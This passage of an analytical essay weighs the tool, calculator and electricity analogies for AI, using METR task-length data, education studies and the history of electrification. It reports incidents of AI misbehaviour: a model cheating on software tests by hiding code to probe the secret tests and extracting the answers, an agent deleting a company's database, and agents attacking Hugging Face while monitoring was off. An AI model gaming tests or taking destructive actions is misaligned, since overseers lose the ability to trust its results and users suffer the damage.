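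| Goal-directedness | has or acquires goals and uses resources to reach them | worked towards targets that Sumner had set |
| Expectation | assigns a value to each available action | hard to judge from the output |
| Decision-making | selects an action and starts it | wrote edits and commands |
| Planning and self-monitoring | carries out sequences of actions over time | completed long tasks within stages that Sumner had ordered |
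| Learning | adjusts when results differ from expectations | corrected code after reviews and failed checks |
| Autonomy | does these things without outside control | made edits without individual approval, under rules that Sumner kept changing |

A hammer has none of the seven capacities. A light switch that responds to movement has the barest beginnings of agency. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that a robotic vacuum cleaner is a modest kind of agent if it maps a room and starts itself when the floor is dusty. They say the same of a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle. Even simple things can have this sort of agency, which should reassure anyone who associates the word "agent" with rebellion. It also means that calling AI an agent tells us very little unless we know which capacities a system has and how far they extend.

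None of this implies a will. The vacuum cleaner chooses its route across the carpet, and people don't conclude that it wants a clean floor. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have conscious experience, although they add that very little is understood about it. In systems that build models of themselves, they do see the beginnings of a more limited ability to represent one's own states and use them to guide action, which a system could have without feeling anything.

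A system's lack of a will doesn't show that people choose its steps. Chai and Railton's best example is the corporation. A company has no single mind and no feelings, yet it can pursue goals, own property and outlive all its members, and courts can fine it or break it up. A defender of the hammer comparison can object that a company gets its agency from its staff, who have minds. The objection has some force, but the vacuum cleaner and AlphaZero have no staff, and both select their actions.

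The evidence about aims favours those who call AI a tool more than Harari's image suggests. Chai and Railton say that people still specify most of the end goals of AI agents, and that the agents' freedom consists mainly in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans. Their example is a driverless taxi. The passenger names a destination and the car does the rest, including making split-second decisions. The claim that such a car has no aims of its own is roughly true if it means that the car didn't decide to go to the airport, but false if it means that a person chose each turn.

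Much of the risk comes from those sub-goals. An agent asked to buy a cinema ticket may look up film reviews, apply preferences it inferred from earlier requests and pay for a seat. The user might be delighted, or might have wanted a say in choosing the film. This problem doesn't arise with a hammer, because nothing is left to decide between the user's aim and the blow.

Chai and Railton expect the freedom to grow. They point out that people and animals revise their end goals as well as their plans, and that the idea of agency doesn't require an outsider to set the goal. More speculatively, they suggest that people should perhaps start developing practices in which AI agents take part in decisions that affect them, partly because such agents will have a concern with freedom, security and resources. Their seven capacities aren't enough to support this proposal. A vacuum cleaner needs electricity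 to clean, but that need doesn't entitle it to take part in household decisions. They could defend the proposal as prudent because capable agents may cooperate better if they have some standing, but nobody yet has much evidence for that prediction.

### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and to other things, in particular social situations. They reject the assumption, shared by both sides of this debate, that agency is a property of an individual system, so they think it makes no sense to say that AI has some, has none or is getting more. Their view draws on anthropology, where scholars broadly define agency as a socially and culturally mediated capacity to act (Vorhölter, 2024, *Agency*).

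Timaite and Castelle borrow a scheme from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers control over one's behavior and the ability to design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent, that it has a right to act and give its reasons, and that it has duties. Timaite and Castelle then examine six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six include control and purposeful design of behavior. Only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes any form of accountability, an obligation to return favors.

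They ask whether people who use AI agents today would blame the agent for a failure, consider it truly answerable for what it did, or give it a gift and expect one in return. They conclude that the industry's many "agents" have very little agency, because these questions sound absurd to most people.

On this account, agency is a kind of licence, so an official decision can remove it overnight, which a list of capacities does not explain. California has both granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars to operate on its roads. When a state withdraws a permit, it changes what the cars may do and who is willing to treat them as drivers, even if their software stays the same.

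But the software that chose when to brake on Monday would choose the same way on Tuesday, with or without the permit. Timaite and Castelle have shown that accountability depends on other people, but not that control does, and their own scheme lists control separately. Railway's system deleted PocketOS's database without anyone first having to regard the sender as an agent. Timaite and Castelle also predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent". By their standard they may still be right in 2026, since few people expect presents from the software that translated Bun, but this mostly reflects how demanding the standard is rather than what the software can do.

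They are more persuasive when they discuss who benefits from the word. If the public believes that a model acts for itself, its developer can blame the model when something goes wrong. They call the legal version "agency washing", in which a company would escape liability because a court had recognized its product as a person. This is a good reason to be careful about saying that an agent "decided" to do something, as if that ended the inquiry. The developer chose the training, someone chose the permissions, and people can examine those choices whatever they call the system.

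### Tools that change their users

Critics of the instrumental view were writing about ordinary tools long before anyone worried about AI agents. Martin Heidegger accepted in the 1950s that technology is a means to human ends, but thought that this description, though correct, missed what was essential about it. Langdon Winner asked in the title of a 1980 essay whether artifacts have politics. Timaite and Castelle say that scholars often cite the essay to show how a technology can establish or maintain a social order because of its place in social life. Bruno Latour went further and counted anything that makes a difference to events as an actor, including a hammer or a door closer.

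Latour's definition is too broad to help here, because if everything that makes a difference is an actor, then an agent and a hammer are both actors and the comparison stands. Winner's question is more useful. Sarkar mentions systems that learned to detect hate speech from examples labelled by people, and were substantially more likely to classify tweets in African-American Vernacular English as abusive. A moderator who installed such a system to protect people from abuse would have silenced some of them instead, though neither the moderator nor the system intended this. The bias came from the labels and was present before the moderator used the system.

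Tools can also change the people who use them. At the hearing where he called GPT-4 a tool, Altman said he worried that users would exercise less of their own judgment as the models improved. Chai and Railton cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people deferred to AI even when they had evidence against its advice. Margaryan relates that in 1960 the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider hoped people would set the goals and computers would do the routine work, but admitted that people might end up serving the machines.

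Someone who calls AI a tool can accept all of this. A satellite navigation system can leave its owner unable to read a map even though it has no aims. The older critics refute the instrumental view's claim that effects come only from users and their purposes, but not its claim that tools have no aims. Margaryan is therefore consistent when she calls AI a tool and also warns that the logic built into AI tools may diminish people's autonomy and exploit their attention. The criticism does apply to someone who says "it's just a tool" and means that only the use matters, which is what Frank Elavsky objected to.

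The older objection is also limited, because it applies equally to the hammer, the map and the hate-speech filter and so doesn't explain what is new about a system that acts. A biased filter does the same narrow task each time it runs. An agent can combine its permissions in ways that neither its developer nor its user listed beforehand, and it can take different routes on two runs with the same instruction. Someone who had learned from Winner to examine the values built into a tool would still need to ask how much the tool will do before anyone checks what it has done.

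### Sold as workers, defended as tools

Companies have good commercial reasons to drop the word "tool". *What LLMs mean for "Agency"*, a newsletter essay, distinguishes a tool, which people give commands, from an agent, which they give an objective and leave to finish the job with the resources available. To a buyer with a large payroll, the prospect of an agent doing the work without employees is worth far more than a tool that helps employees work faster.

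The industry talks about AI agents as if they were employees. In January 2025 Jensen Huang said, "Future IT department is HR for AI agents", which Chai and Railton quote at the head of a chapter. Human resources departments manage people rather than tools. Timaite and Castelle quote Altman's claim that year that AI agents joining the workforce as virtual employees would lead to "great, broadly-distributed outcomes". In 2023 he had reassured the senators that GPT-4 did tasks, not jobs.

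Altman's change of vocabulary is defensible, since he was describing one model in 2023 and a different kind of product in 2025. He could also say that a virtual employee is still not a creature, because it can do an employee's work, such as filling in forms and writing code, without being conscious or wanting anything.

The first claim becomes a problem when a speaker uses it to suggest that the user remains in charge of what happens. As Chai and Railton point out, a driverless car that needed its passenger to specify each action would be useless as a taxi. A seller can't honestly advertise an agent's freedom to choose its steps and then tell a worried public that the user controls it like a hammer.

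It also weakens the policy that Montgomery built on the word in 2023. Rules for particular uses work best when someone can say in advance what a product is for, as with a program that reads scans. Chai and Railton point out that AI agents can act in virtually any domain, so the standards for them must be far more general than those of medicine or public safety. The newsletter essay argues that the plan to replace workers is unlikely to go smoothly even for the buyers, because nobody can delegate practical power without making room for a perspective other than their own. Employers have long known this about the people they hire, who sometimes finish a job in a way the employer would never have chosen.

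## The calculator and the claim that results can be checked

Someone who accepts that an AI agent chooses its own steps can still call it a tool by comparing it to a calculator. Few people who press the square-root key know how the calculator finds the answer, and they don't need to. The same keys always produce the same number. Arithmetic determines the correct answer in advance, and a user who doubts the result can work it out on paper.

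The comparison to a calculator is therefore mainly about whether people can foresee the result. If AI's results were as predictable as a calculator's, it would matter much less who chose the steps.

### Two meanings of "calculator for words"

The phrase "calculator for words" goes back at least to Simon Willison's *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"* (April 2023). Willison used it to advise people to paste in the text they cared about and have the model summarize it, extract facts from it or rewrite it. He thought they were wrong to use chatbots as search engines, because a model can't retain every fact in its training text and will produce a convincing answer anyway.

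In June 2023, Sam Altman told students in Tokyo that ChatGPT was "sort of like a calculator for words" and that teaching and assessment would have to change, The Japan Times (2023) reported. Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024) reports that he likened the uproar over ChatGPT in schools to earlier alarm over calculators, which he considered overblown. Willison's advice does not depend on whether that historical comparison holds.

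Willison also published two objections to his own comparison. Andy Baio pointed out that a calculator always gives the same answer to the same input, while a language model does not. Anthony Bucci added that a calculator has a well-defined set of uses and behaves as its users expect, while people use chatbots in ways that nobody has specified.

### Why two runs differ

A language model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step engineers call sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

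Suppose an agent is writing to a customer of the online shop and has got as far as "We charged your card". The model gives "twice" a probability of 0.6, "again" 0.3 and "incorrectly" 0.1. Two independent runs agree on this word if both draw "twice", both draw "again" or both draw "incorrectly":

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46

The two runs are therefore slightly more likely to differ than to agree. If a reply contained ten choices as open as this one, two runs would agree on all ten about once in 2,400 attempts. Most words are far more predictable than this, but the model calculates each word from the text before it, so one early difference can lead to two very different replies. A difference between "twice" and "again" hardly matters, but an agent may also have to choose between "refund" and "delete", where a difference could have serious consequences.

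Lowering a setting called temperature reduces the variation. Changing it from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The probabilities in the example become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and two runs agree about 65 percent of the time. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable word. The same input then gives the same output unless the provider replaces the model or two words are so close in probability that small rounding differences between computers can change which one is chosen.

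A repeatable output can still be wrong. Suppose someone asks when a contract ends, and the model gives the wrong year a probability of 0.6 and the right year 0.3. With sampling, a user who asks several times will probably see different answers and become suspicious. At a temperature of zero, the user gets the wrong year every time, and the consistency makes it look more trustworthy.

People can be fooled by a consistent machine even when its answers are easy to check. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes an American experiment in which researchers rigged calculators to give wrong answers. One problem asked for the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, and in CSIRO's example the calculator shows 60 instead of 52. Only about one in five of the 120 students noticed anything wrong, and at the end only four said they thought the calculator was faulty.

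Those students could have found the error with pencil and paper. People seldom check calculators, and this rarely causes problems because ordinary calculators almost never fail. Failing to check a language model is much riskier.

Checking a model's writing is also more work than checking a sum. A sum has one right answer, but a long report has many acceptable summaries, so a model that writes a different one each time is not necessarily making a mistake. The user has to judge whether a given summary is accurate, which can take as long as reading the report. Willison recommended supplying the model with the facts, which lets the user check the answer against them. The check is still necessary, because a model can add to the facts it is given. Willison had caught the chatbots Bing and Bard adding invented details to answers that should have come entirely from their search results.

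### Errors over fifty steps

An accountant can do fifty sums in a row on a calculator without worrying that it will make an error. An AI agent also works in a long series of steps, but each step can fail, and small failure rates compound quickly. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that fifty steps all succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. At 95 percent per step, it falls to about 8 percent.

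This calculation assumes that one error ruins the job, but agents often notice errors and repair them. An agent that gets 5 percent of its steps wrong but catches and fixes four out of five of those errors effectively fails at only 1 percent of its steps. Its chance of finishing fifty steps rises from 8 percent to 60 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced its measure of task length, attributes the growth in what models can do mainly to their being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

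An agent can repair an error only if it has some way to detect it. A program that crashes produces an error message, and in the Bun project the tests and reviewing instances exposed many faults. A wrong guess about what the owner wanted may produce no message, and every later step will build on it. Some errors, such as the deletion at PocketOS, cause damage before the agent can correct them.

Results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, show another way in which failures are not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at a task would have all succeeded or all failed only about 3 percent of the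 time. GPT-5 failed largely because certain tasks were beyond it. Retrying those tasks would not have helped, but users could rely on the model for tasks they had learned it could do.

### METR's task lengths

METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying professionals to do it. It runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Task length measures how hard a task is for people, and the agent typically works several times faster than they do.

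*tdko's Shortform* (2025), on the forum LessWrong, relayed METR's figures for GPT-5 in August 2025, which put its horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 percent success but only 25 minutes at 80 percent. People would not accept a calculator that failed one time in five. METR publishes no horizon at 99 percent, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A curve of the same general kind through GPT-5's two figures, on a logarithmic scale of time, would put its 99 percent horizon at about half a minute. This extrapolation is crude, but it shows how far "usually succeeds" is from the reliability people expect of a calculator.

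METR's 2025 paper found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that by April the horizon was about three hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February. The uncertainty had grown too. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

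Claude Mythos Preview then reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 percent success. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with that task set, in which only five of the 228 tasks were that long or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays press reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the "week" is less certain than the earlier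 figures.

The models did worse when the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI for its researchers, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But few tasks tested judgment, so nobody can yet say how quickly this ability is growing.

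METR warns against reading too much into its time horizons. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, and reports similar growth but very different task lengths.

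Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. He draws partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work, which includes the fact that mistakes have serious consequences in very few of the tasks. His conclusion goes too far, because a model that finishes tasks its predecessors could not has clearly improved at something. But the list matters for the calculator comparison, because a high score on tasks where mistakes have few consequences is poor evidence that an agent is safe to leave alone with a company's database.

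Records of real work look much less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded without help on 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The figure for tasks of four to eight hours was 35 percent. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, at 79 percent for monitoring a model's training but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

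Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty software. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Part of the gap arises because an expert who knows a project finishes a task much faster than METR's newcomers would, perhaps up to ten times faster. Naam attributes much of the rest to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks leave out because a program must be able to mark each task right or wrong.

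### Proofs, tests and their limits

The calculator comparison fits best where a program can do the checking. In a formal proof, a mathematician or a model writes every step in a language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the ones before. The check works the same way whether the author understood the proof or guessed at it. People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they wanted to prove, but they don't have to read the whole proof.

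*AI #196*, a newsletter from November 2026, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. A commentator's summary is weak evidence for such a large claim. But no person could carefully read 17.4 million lines, so a machine check is the only reason to take a proof of that length seriously.

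Software tests are weaker, because a test covers only the cases its author thought of, and even Bun's very large test suite missed some faults. A model may also find a way to pass the test without doing the job. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, which makes a finding this unflattering to OpenAI more credible.

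Unlike a calculator, an AI model can get the right answer by gaining access to the answer key. METR could not settle on a time horizon for the model. The Decoder reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

Even a perfect check of the result doesn't show everything an agent did along the way. A calculator changes nothing outside itself while it works, but an agent could email a hundred customers while repairing a shop's payment code, and the code could still pass every test.

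Developers also train models on work that can be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a program can mark the answers, and it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. As a result, models tend to be best at the work people can most easily check. A manager who has seen an agent do excellent work on code might reasonably trust it with a hiring plan, where its errors would be more likely and harder to spot.

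### Calculators and chatbots in school

At Harvard, Altman mocked the old fear that mathematical education would end once nobody had to calculate a sine by hand. He may well be right that schools overreacted to the calculator. Whether they will adapt as easily to chatbots depends on how much of the pupil's work each machine takes over. A calculator multiplies 17 by 24 once the pupil has worked out that the problem calls for multiplication, but a chatbot can also read the problem, choose the method and write the explanation.

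In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) looked for signs of this in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online learning program run by their employer, McGraw Hill. They compared word problems, which a student can easily give to a chatbot, with problems that require work on an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on the word problems fell by 26.9 percent among college students, 31.3 percent among high-school students and 9.0 percent among middle-school students, with no detectable change in Grade 5.

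Cosyn and Kurd-Misto also examined placement tests and concluded that students had learned less, which suggests that the drop in time was not simply more efficient study. Nobody assigned these students to use AI or avoid it, so other changes may have contributed. Still, the difference between the two kinds of problem is what one would expect if students were giving the word problems to a chatbot.

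A randomized experiment at Middlebury College gave a more encouraging result (Contractor and Reyes, 2026, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*). Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision, some with AI and some without. They all took one test without help right afterward and another a week later. Students who had used AI scored higher on both tests, though by less on the second. The gains lasted for those who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. If students chose how to use it, some of that difference may come from the students rather than the method. The experiment also covered only one assignment, so it can't rule out the slower loss that the ALEKS records suggest.

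*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports an exploratory randomized trial in five British secondary schools, where human tutors supervised LearnLM, a model adapted for teaching. The trial found immediate benefits but did not follow pupils long enough to show whether the benefits lasted.

A generative AI tutor does things that no calculator does. Garvey (2026), in *Generative AI is not just a tool for learning*, points out that it arranges the explanation, puts some interpretations ahead of others and suggests what to think about next. He worries that words such as "tool" and "assistant" keep teachers from noticing this. One reader replied that generative AI is no more a tool for thinking than a car is a tool for walking.

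The car comparison applies well to essays. Altman told his Harvard interviewer that writing a paper "the old-fashioned way is not going to be the thing". Teachers set essays mainly so that students will do the thinking needed to write them, so the loss would be greater than if teachers wanted the papers themselves.

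## Electricity and the claim that AI will spread and be made safe

In early 2017, Andrew Ng told an audience at Stanford's business school that AI would transform industry as electricity had a century earlier. Ng was then chief scientist at Baidu Research, part of the Chinese search company. Lynch (2017) quotes him as saying that he had a hard time thinking of an industry AI would not transform "in the next several years". He also said "AI is the new electricity" in a conference keynote reported by Knowledge at Wharton.

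The comparison to electricity is about a whole economy, so most objections to comparing AI to a hammer or a calculator don't apply to it. Someone can accept that an AI agent chooses its own steps and makes mistakes, and still expect AI to spread through society and become safe the way electricity did.

Ng used arguments other than the comparison to electricity to calm fears about AI. He saw no clear path to sentient AI, thought it might take hundreds or thousands of years, and compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He did think it was reasonable to fear that AI would compete directly with many people for their jobs, and he said that hype about evil AI was whitewashing this problem. He wanted the government to pay unemployed people to study. His remark about Mars is a reply only to people who think that dangerous AI has to be sentient, and the agents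 that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not need sentience to do so.

Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, made a bolder comparison at Davos in January 2018, when he called AI "more profound than electricity or fire", according to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018). He has also conceded that fire "kills people, too", as HotHardware's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Likens Artificial Intelligence To A Fire* reports. He repeated the comparison in a 2023 interview quoted by Fortune, and said AI would one day be "far more capable than anything we've ever seen before". If so, the history of electricity is a weaker guide to AI.

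Sam Altman is more interested in how electricity is sold. At a BlackRock summit in Washington in March 2026, he described a future where intelligence is a utility and "people buy it from us on a meter" for whatever use they like (IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell* has the full remark). He hoped to make it "too cheap to meter", an old promise of the energy industry that he admitted "didn't quite work". The customer would set every aim and the company would only supply the power. But companies that sell electricity by meter usually answer to a regulator for their prices and service, and Altman did not mention one. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* points out that utilities also come with public subsidies, and recalls that Altman once said the government would end up as AI's "insurer of last resort".

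### Why factories waited for the motor

Economists call electricity and the internal combustion engine general-purpose technologies (GPTs, unrelated to the GPT in ChatGPT), meaning that people use them across the economy and that they prompt further inventions. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, list four criteria that other economists proposed: wide scope for improvement, a broad range of uses, use in many products and processes, and strong links with other new technologies. They worry that people apply the concept too broadly, to the waterwheel, the laser, the factory system and even chemical engineering. AI probably meets all four criteria, but none of them concerns safety.

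The concept does help to explain delay. Edison's first commercial power station opened in New York in September 1882, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. David (1990) reports that in 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats the factory figure. David was writing when economists wondered why computers had done so little for productivity. He remarked that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos, the machines that generate current, "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

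Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains what held the factories back. A steam engine or waterwheel turned long iron or steel shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. Factory owners then brought in electricity in stages:

1. They replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
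2. They divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor.
3. They gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts.

The first change saved some money but left the work as it was. The last let owners build lighter, single-story factories, arrange machines in the order the work required, and alter one department without shutting down the rest. Few owners would tear down a serviceable factory for these advantages, so most waited until they needed a new one. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. By David and Wright's figures, manufacturing output in that decade outgrew the capital and labor that went into it by more than 5 percent a year, compared with less than 1 percent a year over the previous three decades.

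Electricity was not the only cause. The end of mass immigration from Europe had raised industrial wages by 50 to 70 percent relative to other prices, which pushed firms to use labor more efficiently, and the 1920s were a good time to invest. *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* compares the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and finds no clear productivity bonus from electric power. The usual account, which is based on the United States, may therefore partly reflect conditions specific to that country.

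Electricity gives good reason to expect a delay between an invention and its benefits, but the forty years it took are a poor guide to how long other technologies will take. The IMF (2025) notes that computing raised productivity much faster than steam had, and concludes that societies have become better at using new technologies.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. They were arguing against people who expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to arrive soon and change everything at once.

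*AI as Normal Technology* starts from the same gap that David found in the factories. A new capability does little until somebody turns it into a product, people learn to use it, and organizations and laws change around it. Narayanan's World Bank slides, which have the same title, illustrate the stages with language models, an AI code editor, and individuals who use the editor to create simple apps. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model does not remove the limits on the later stages. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

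Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that if AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, and deployment is slow, institutions have time and many opportunities to intervene. They also expect people and organizations to remain in control. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they predict that a growing share of human work will consist of working with AI and controlling it. They therefore disagree with anyone who expects AI to become safe without that work.

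The essay drew many replies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI systems gradually become able to replace people in most of what they do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may explain some of its readership but doesn't show that the essay is wrong. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, had a more serious objection. He thinks everything depends on whether AI can improve itself, with each generation building a more capable one, and he was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed this.

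Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate title, since "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They called AI's social effects over the next three to five years "anyone's guess". On self-improvement, they answered that a better technical design can't remove the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI, because those obstacles lie outside the system, in the world where people have to adopt it. In a footnote they added that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

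People who cite the essay to reassure others tend to leave out these concessions. Its argument also gives less reason to oppose regulation than its title suggests. A legal scholar points out in a Jotwell review that the argument does not extend to laws against the harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks arise when it is deployed, "not when it is developed." The attack on Hugging Face has since tested that premise. No customer had adopted the research model behind most of the attack, so slow adoption by industry did not delay the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI had left its monitoring off, and monitoring is the kind of outside control they recommend. That reply fits their view that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals. But they also wrote that such control "doesn't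 even seem particularly hard", and OpenAI, a leading developer, failed at it during its own tests.

### Many users, fewer firms

Whether AI is spreading slowly depends on what one counts. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and a popular chart shows it growing faster than Instagram, Netflix and Spotify did. Narayanan and Kapoor call the chart misleading because Spotify was invitation-only at first, Netflix charged a subscription, and social networks are of little use until one's friends join. They add that ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million. In October 2025, however, Altman put the number of weekly users at 800 million.

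American firms have moved more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, track responses to a Census Bureau question about whether a business uses AI. The share answering yes rose quickly, from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, but almost four in five firms still did not report using AI.

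Such figures are hard to compare over time. At the conference where Ng gave his keynote, James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute said that about 20 percent of firms had adopted AI in a few areas. The figures don't show that AI adoption by American businesses stalled between that conference and 2026, because McKinsey and the Census Bureau asked different firms different questions, and the technology has changed almost completely.

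The counts of users and of firms support different conclusions because they measure different stages of adoption. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot because the networks and devices are already there. An electric lamp needed a power station, a cable in the street and wires in the wall, so by the time a family had electric light, much of the work of adopting it was done. People can start using AI without new wiring, but firms still have to reorganize around it, as factories were rebuilt for electricity. For a bank or a hospital, that means changing who does what, who checks it and who is liable. A survey of firms can also miss employees who use ChatGPT on their own, and it may count a business where one bookkeeper uses AI the same as one that has reorganized around it.

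Even a count of active users is weak evidence of how they use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. Among American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent between 2023 and 2024. These figures predate the agents of 2026, but they show that far more people can have access to AI than use it seriously.

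Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have the stronger argument about the economy, at least so far. But slow adoption protects people much less against harm from a single user. A bank may take ten years to reorganize around AI, while a criminal can use AI to help break into the bank without reorganizing anything. A careless firm may also give an AI agent passwords with broad access on the first day it uses one. Slow average adoption gives lawmakers time to prepare for lost jobs and changed professions, but not for the great damage a few early users might do.

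### How electricity became safe

There was a good case that electricity was safer than what it replaced. IEEE (2018), the engineers' association, describes how early customers learned that electric light would not suffocate them or set the house on fire with an open flame. Electric motors also removed the need for belts running through factory ceilings, where the holes for the belts let fires spread from floor to floor. Someone who expects AI to prevent more accidents than it causes, for example by driving better than tired people do, can fairly cite this part of the history.

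But electricity also killed people in new ways. In October 1889, a lineman named John Feeks died in a tangle of overhead wires in Manhattan while a crowd watched from the street, and the city soon began cutting down dangerous wires. Bad wiring also started fires, which cost insurance companies money and gave them a reason to find out which equipment was safe.

Several protections followed, and most of them needed both an engineer and somebody with the power to require them. Insulation keeps current inside the wire, and a fuse cuts the current when it gets too high. Wiring codes specify how thick a wire must be and where it may run. American insurers, engineers and manufacturers agreed on a national code in 1897. In 1894, an engineer named William Merrill had founded the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, where insurers could have equipment tested before it reached the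 public. Where states and cities adopted the code as law, inspectors could refuse to approve a badly wired house.

David and Wright say that electrification gained real momentum after 1914 to 1917, when the rates charged by state-regulated utilities fell substantially. These utilities had largely escaped regulation by towns and cities, which made it easier to raise money for large regional networks. This gives some support to the view that a patchwork of local rules holds a technology back, but the utilities were still regulated, by states instead of by towns and cities.

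Even the spread of electricity needed government help. The 1940 census found electric light in 78.7 percent of occupied American homes. Almost all city homes had it, but far fewer rural homes did. Private companies saw little profit in running lines to scattered farms, so from 1935 the federal government lent money to build them.

Electricity became safe through decades of regulation. The national code came fifteen years after Edison's power station, and about seven more decades passed before it began to require the devices that protect people from many fatal shocks. If AI becomes safe "like electricity", we should expect deaths, investigations, compulsory standards and several rounds of correction along the way. People who use the comparison to argue against AI regulation leave out the regulation that made electricity safe.

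### What a fuse can limit

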